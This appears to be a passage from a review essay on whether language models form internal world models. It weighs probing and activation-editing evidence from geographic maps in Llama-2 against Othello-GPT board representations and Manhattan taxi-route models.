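Chen and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to predict a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. When they moved Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and its scores for Japan, China and South Korea fell. These shifts were too small to change the predicted country.

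They took this as evidence of an internal model of space, but country labels would produce the same result. If the model stores only labels, the probe's longitude direction is a weighted sum of them. Moving an activation west along that direction strengthens the labels of western countries in general and weakens those of eastern ones, so Brazil's score would rise along with Argentina's. Any test whose outcome is a country or a region has this problem. Separating the two explanations would require moving a place within one country and checking, for instance, whether the model now puts it north of a nearby town.

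### Changing a date or a latitude

Numerical answers allow finer tests. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, looked for the few directions in a model's activations that best predicted its answers about birth years, latitudes, longitudes and other quantities. As they pushed the activations further along one of these directions, Llama-2-13B's answer for the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper moved from the correct 1902 to 1929, 1957 and 1968. Century labels can't explain changes within the twentieth century, although decade labels might. The changes weren't smooth. Along another direction, the answer jumped from 1883 to 1619, and a still stronger push brought it back to 1888.

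Stating a number is still simple recall. None of the interventions described here involves asking a model for the distance between two real cities, but El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues came close to Davis's test in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) by asking for comparisons. Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, had to say whether one person was born or died before another, or whether one place was at a higher latitude than another. They used only people and places for which the model had already given the correct number.

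With the best of ten wordings, the model correctly answered about 75% of the questions about births and deaths, but only 56% of the questions about latitude, where guessing would give 50%. It could state the two latitudes separately but could hardly compare them. Davis expected this kind of failure, although newer models may well do better.

El-Shangiti and colleagues also edited the activation of the second person or place in each question. For births and deaths, this changed the model's answer clearly more often than edits in a random direction did. For latitude, the difference was smaller, and they concluded that the direction they edited along may not matter for that property. Their measure counts any change of answer, including changes opposite to the expected one, so even the results for dates don't fully show that the model compares two positions on a timeline.

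### Positions described in the text

Later work has examined positions that the prompt describes, which a model can't simply recall. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama-3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table". They found a direction in the activations for each of six spatial relations, added one of these directions to the activation and prompted the model for the object's position. The model's answer matched the added relation in 74.3% of 600 cases.

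| Relation added | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Above | 100% |
| Below | 100% |
| Left | 100% |
| Right | 79% |
| In front | 62% |
| Behind | 5% |

Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it consists of several tokens, but this doesn't explain the failure on "behind", which is a single word. A more serious problem is that they added the direction at the last token, just before the model answered. The edit may only have made the word "above" more likely, without changing an object's position in any internal representation of the scene. A stronger test would edit the position earlier and then ask a question whose answer depends on it indirectly.

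*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this with multi-step tasks. In one, a model reads a starting position and a list of movements and must give the final position. Probes on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.4, far below the scores for famous places. When An's team replaced activations in layers 14 to 18 with activations for a different position, the model's answers shifted towards that position. The same replacement in the final layers had little effect.

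The model therefore uses some of this information for positions it has to work out. But when it had to track which way someone was facing after a series of turns, it answered at close to chance, and probes found almost no trace of the direction. The features that mattered for one type of task overlapped by only 12 to 18% with those for another, which is hard to reconcile with a single map used for every task. An and colleagues also note that the coordinates fade in the last layers, and infer that the model integrates them only weakly into its answers. That inference is less secure, since the model may already have used the coordinates by then.

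### Does longitude wrap around?

Davis complained that longitude doesn't join up at the ends of the map, which is partly a result of using a linear probe. Chen and colleagues avoided some of this problem by training probes to minimize error measured as distance over the Earth's surface instead of in degrees. With GPT-Neo, the resulting map separated China from Japan, which the ordinary probe had mixed together. This shows that the choice of probe affects the map, but not that the model stores longitude as a circle.

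Feuerstein and colleagues tested more directly whether longitude wraps around in the model. They divided well-known cities into three stretches of longitude and drew a separate axis for each. The correlation between the cities' order along the axis and their true order was 0.79 from Manhattan east to Budapest, 0.45 from Budapest to Tokyo and 0.85 from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan. Because the order doesn't break down at the date line, they suggest that the model may represent longitude as a circle. But the three stretches need not join into a circle, and the text for each city included its country, so knowing the order of the countries could have been enough to produce these correlations.

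A sphere would fit the Earth even better than a circle. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the wave theory to spheres. They reanalyzed activations for 188 stars and constellations and found the predicted patterns, the spherical equivalent of waves, in five of seven language models. A weaker version appeared in word vectors from just four stargazing guides. So language models can arrange stars on a surface with no edges, but whether they do the same with cities remains open.

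### A model that computes with a curve

The clearest example of a model using such geometry comes from a 2025 study by Gurnee and several colleagues at Anthropic. They examined how a language model determines when to start a new line of text, a task that involves counting. Karkada and colleagues cite the study as a case in which the model uses a curved arrangement of its activations to do this. They also cite work showing that models use wave-like patterns for arithmetic that wraps around, such as finding the month five months after November. The geometry is part of the calculation in these cases, but the experiments on places have not yet established that it is in theirs.

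## The Othello-GPT evidence and how far it extends

The evidence that a network uses its internal map is much stronger for Othello than for geography. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, which starts with four discs in the center. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. Othello-GPT receives only a list of squares, such as F4, in the order of play. The list doesn't include which discs changed color, so the network has to compute the state of the board from the moves.

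A short program can do the same calculation exactly, so researchers know the correct board after every move. They can also change one disc in the network's internal board, work out which moves would then be legal, and check whether the network switches to those moves.

### Editing the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its top choice of next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It had not simply memorized games, since a network trained without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

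Linear probes that classified each square of the board as black, white or empty got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% they got wrong on an untrained network. Probes that were themselves small neural networks got only 1.7% wrong in the best layer. Training must have put this information in the network, rather than the probe learning the rules of Othello on its own, because the same kind of probe got about 26% of squares wrong on the untrained network.

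In 1,000 positions, Li's team then adjusted the network's activations in small steps until the probe's output changed for one chosen square. They compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. The network averaged 2.68 errors without the adjustment and 0.12 with it.

They repeated this with 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have encountered these boards in training, so it is hard to see how memorized links between lists of moves could have produced the right answers. No edit to a language model's representation of a city's location has had such a precise effect.

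### "Mine" and "yours"

Li's team concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had done poorly because of how the squares were labelled. A linear probe trained to classify each square as black, white or empty was about 75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99.6% when the labels were "mine", "yours" and empty, from the point of view of the player about to move.

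The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and the legal moves depend only on which discs are the current player's and which are the opponent's. A black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, and a weighted sum can't easily swap the labels according to whose turn it is. Using the "mine" and "yours" labels, Nanda and colleagues could edit the network's representation of the board by adding a single direction to the activations at each layer. This reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as the more complicated method had achieved.

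A probe's score therefore depends partly on whether the researcher's labels match the variables the network uses. The same is true for Llama-2, since Gurnee and Tegmark chose latitude and longitude as labels but doubted that the model uses them.

To test how much of the board a probe could get right without knowing which discs had changed color, Garg used a baseline that had data on who placed each disc and when, but left every disc in its original color. It classified 80% of squares correctly as black, white or empty, so the linear probe's 74% in Garg's replication was no evidence that the network computes the changes. When the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, the baseline scored 81% and the linear probe 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. Perfect accuracy is possible in Othello because the moves determine the board. A baseline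 that predicted some of the color changes with simple rules would narrow the gap, but Garg did not test one.

### A board that the network doesn't use

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, showed why the edits were necessary. They trained smaller versions of the network, down to a single layer. The smallest played legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from one-layer networks. But editing that internal board did not change their moves in the expected way, whereas a four-layer network did respond to the edits.

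The one-layer result is partly due to the design, because the probe reads the activation after the only layer, and only the final conversion into move scores is left to use the board. Even so, this is a clear case of a probe finding a good representation of the world that the network doesn't appear to use. In the full eight-layer network, Hazineh and colleagues found that edits worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, where the probe was close to its most accurate.

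Edits to a single layer also worked less well late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one at which the whole board becomes readable. Most empty squares are legal moves by the end, so a shortcut that doesn't use the whole board may be enough. But when they edited every layer in late positions, the average error was still only 0.11, so the network seems to use the board as well as a shortcut.

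### Many local rules

The edits show that the network uses an internal representation of the board, but not how it computes one. In 2024, a group of researchers tried to reverse-engineer the computation and found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. Under one rule, if a player has played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent of the player about to move. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it. Some neurons detect patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. There are 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in just three layers identified about three-quarters of them almost perfectly.

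The group found no sign of a single compact algorithm but couldn't rule one out. Their best guess was that the network had learned a "bag of heuristics", which sounds like the enormous collection of correlations that skeptics of world models have in mind.

The reply is that these rules may be close to the best a transformer of this kind can do. As Nanda and colleagues point out, updating the board after each move would require as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, and the network has eight. It also can't start from the finished board of an earlier turn, because that board is ready only at a layer where the current board has to be nearly ready too. Applying many rough rules in parallel and letting them correct each other is a sensible solution. Even a compact program would look like a mass of unrelated local checks if somebody rewrote it to run in parallel.

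I think this reply is largely right about the board, because a patchwork of rules can compute a real representation and the editing experiments show that later layers use it.

 
But rules of thumb can conflict in unusual positions, so a network that relies on them could fail where an exact algorithm would not.

### Consistency, and a map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that legal next moves are weak evidence of a world model. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two different positions can allow the same next moves for a long time before their legal moves differ.

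They therefore tested longer continuations in two ways. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model identifies continuations that are possible after only one of them. A perfect model scores 1 on both.

The Othello network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and recognized practically all the distinguishing continuations. A version that Li's team had trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and recognized 27% of the distinguishing continuations. When Vafa's team replaced a random 10% of each network's moves with other legal moves, the championship network completed a fully legal game only 5% of the time, compared with 97% for the network trained on random games.

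Strategic play may teach a network less about the rules, because good players avoid most of the legal positions. But the championship network also trained on only about 112,000 games, compared with 20 million for the network trained on random games. The number of games clearly matters. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that GPT-2 still made illegal moves 13.6% of the time after training on 200,000 random games.

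The closest parallel to Gurnee and Tegmark's maps is Vafa's team's experiment with taxi routes. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, and took pickup and dropoff points from real taxi rides. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". They trained one model on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest under varying traffic conditions, and a third on random walks through the streets.

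| Training routes | Intersection read correctly by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, with varying traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

All three models chose a legal next turn almost every time, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. But when Vafa and colleagues forced that model to take a random turn at 1% of steps, only 69% of its routes were valid, and at 10% almost none were. These failures cast doubt on whether the model had learned the street map, as its unforced routes and the probe results had suggested.

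They also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The drawing had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. Random errors alone don't explain this, because routes from the true map with errors added at the same rate produced a much more accurate drawing.

The compression test is strict. A model fails on a state if even one of 30 sampled continuations is acceptable after one route but not the other, so a score of 0.50 is better than it sounds. The probe and the tests also measure different things, since a model can represent its location without representing how all the streets connect. The taxi results therefore show that accurate locations, even together with good performance, don't establish that a model has a map it can use in new situations. They don't show that Llama-2 lacks information about where cities are.

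The variety of the training routes seems to matter as well as their number. The model trained on 31 million routes with varying traffic coped no better with detours than the shortest-route model, which had less than a tenth as many routes. The model trained on 91 million random walks coped far better with detours than either.

### Enough of the board to choose a move

Another way to test for a world model is to examine what a network carries over to new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks further on a few examples, and checked their predictions for other games. A network that relies on the board should make the same prediction for any two games that lead to the same board, and often different predictions for different boards.

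Training on Othello did not help the transformer treat the same board alike or distinguish different boards. On the first task it scored 0.70, the same as an untrained transformer. On the second it scored 0.62, compared with 0.84 for the untrained one. In all five types of network tested, the trained networks were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. In a related experiment, networks of a type called Mamba often reconstructed a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one.

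Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks recover "enough of" the board to calculate legal moves. This is compatible with the probe results, because a transformer's middle layers can represent the whole board while further training relies mainly on the features closest to the output, which are about moves. But the finding counts against the networks having a world model in the strong sense.

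### Other models, and the rules themselves

Other work supports the original finding. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Starting from a model already trained on ordinary text usually made the results slightly worse.

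Yuan and Søgaard also found that a linear mapping could match one model's activations to another's, in some cases when fitted without data on which positions corresponded. They report accuracies of up to 99% and consider this much stronger evidence than probes provide. But they used activations from the final layer, just before the models output a move. Those activations could be similar because the models predict the same legal moves, even if they don't share a representation of the board.

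Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, tested how well Othello-GPT follows the rules rather than how it represents the board. They had it play 1,000 games against itself, sampling each move from its own probabilities. The cumulative probability of an illegal move stayed at about 7% or less through the game, and 115 of the 1,000 games contained one. Roughly one move in 500 (0.2%) was therefore illegal, which is much worse than the 0.01% for the network's top choice but still very good.

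Cao and colleagues then inserted illegal moves into games. A linear probe on the network's activations distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, and it often identified which rule an illegal move had broken. So the activations contain information about the rules as well as the position. The team has not yet tested whether the network uses this information.

### Comparing Othello with the Llama-2 maps

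| | Othello-GPT, trained on random games | Llama-2's maps |
|---|---|---|
| Do researchers know the true state? | Yes, the exact board after every move | They know the coordinates, but not which features of geography the model needs |
| Must the model compute it from the input? | Yes, from the whole list of moves | Mostly not; the model can recall facts about a familiar name |
| Do simple baselines fail? | Largely: 81% of squares without color changes, compared with 99% for the probe | Only partly: fixed vectors for Wikipedia subjects reach an R² of 0.79, and the true country alone gives 0.96 |
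| Do edits change behavior as predicted? | Yes, the network switches to the moves that are legal on the altered board | Edits shift some dates and numbers, but tests on cities can't separate coordinates from country labels |

The Othello-GPT experiments show that a network trained only to predict the next item can learn to represent a state its input doesn't spell out, and use that representation. This refutes the general argument that such training can never yield more than surface correlations. It makes a world model in Llama-2 more plausible, but it can't show that Llama-2 has one, or that such a model would include a map.

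The lessons about badly chosen labels and unused information also carry over, and both are reasons to give edits more weight than R².

It is much less safe to assume that a language model's picture of the world is as coherent as Othello-GPT's. Random Othello games cover the possible positions evenly, and almost every prediction depends on the board. People write for a purpose and return to the same subjects, so ordinary text is more like championship games or shortest taxi routes. Language models train on far more data than any of these networks, which may compensate. But predicting text rarely requires exact coordinates. If models learn only what helps them predict, as the 2025 results on Othello suggest, Llama-2 would learn which country a town is in much more readily than how far it is from the next town.
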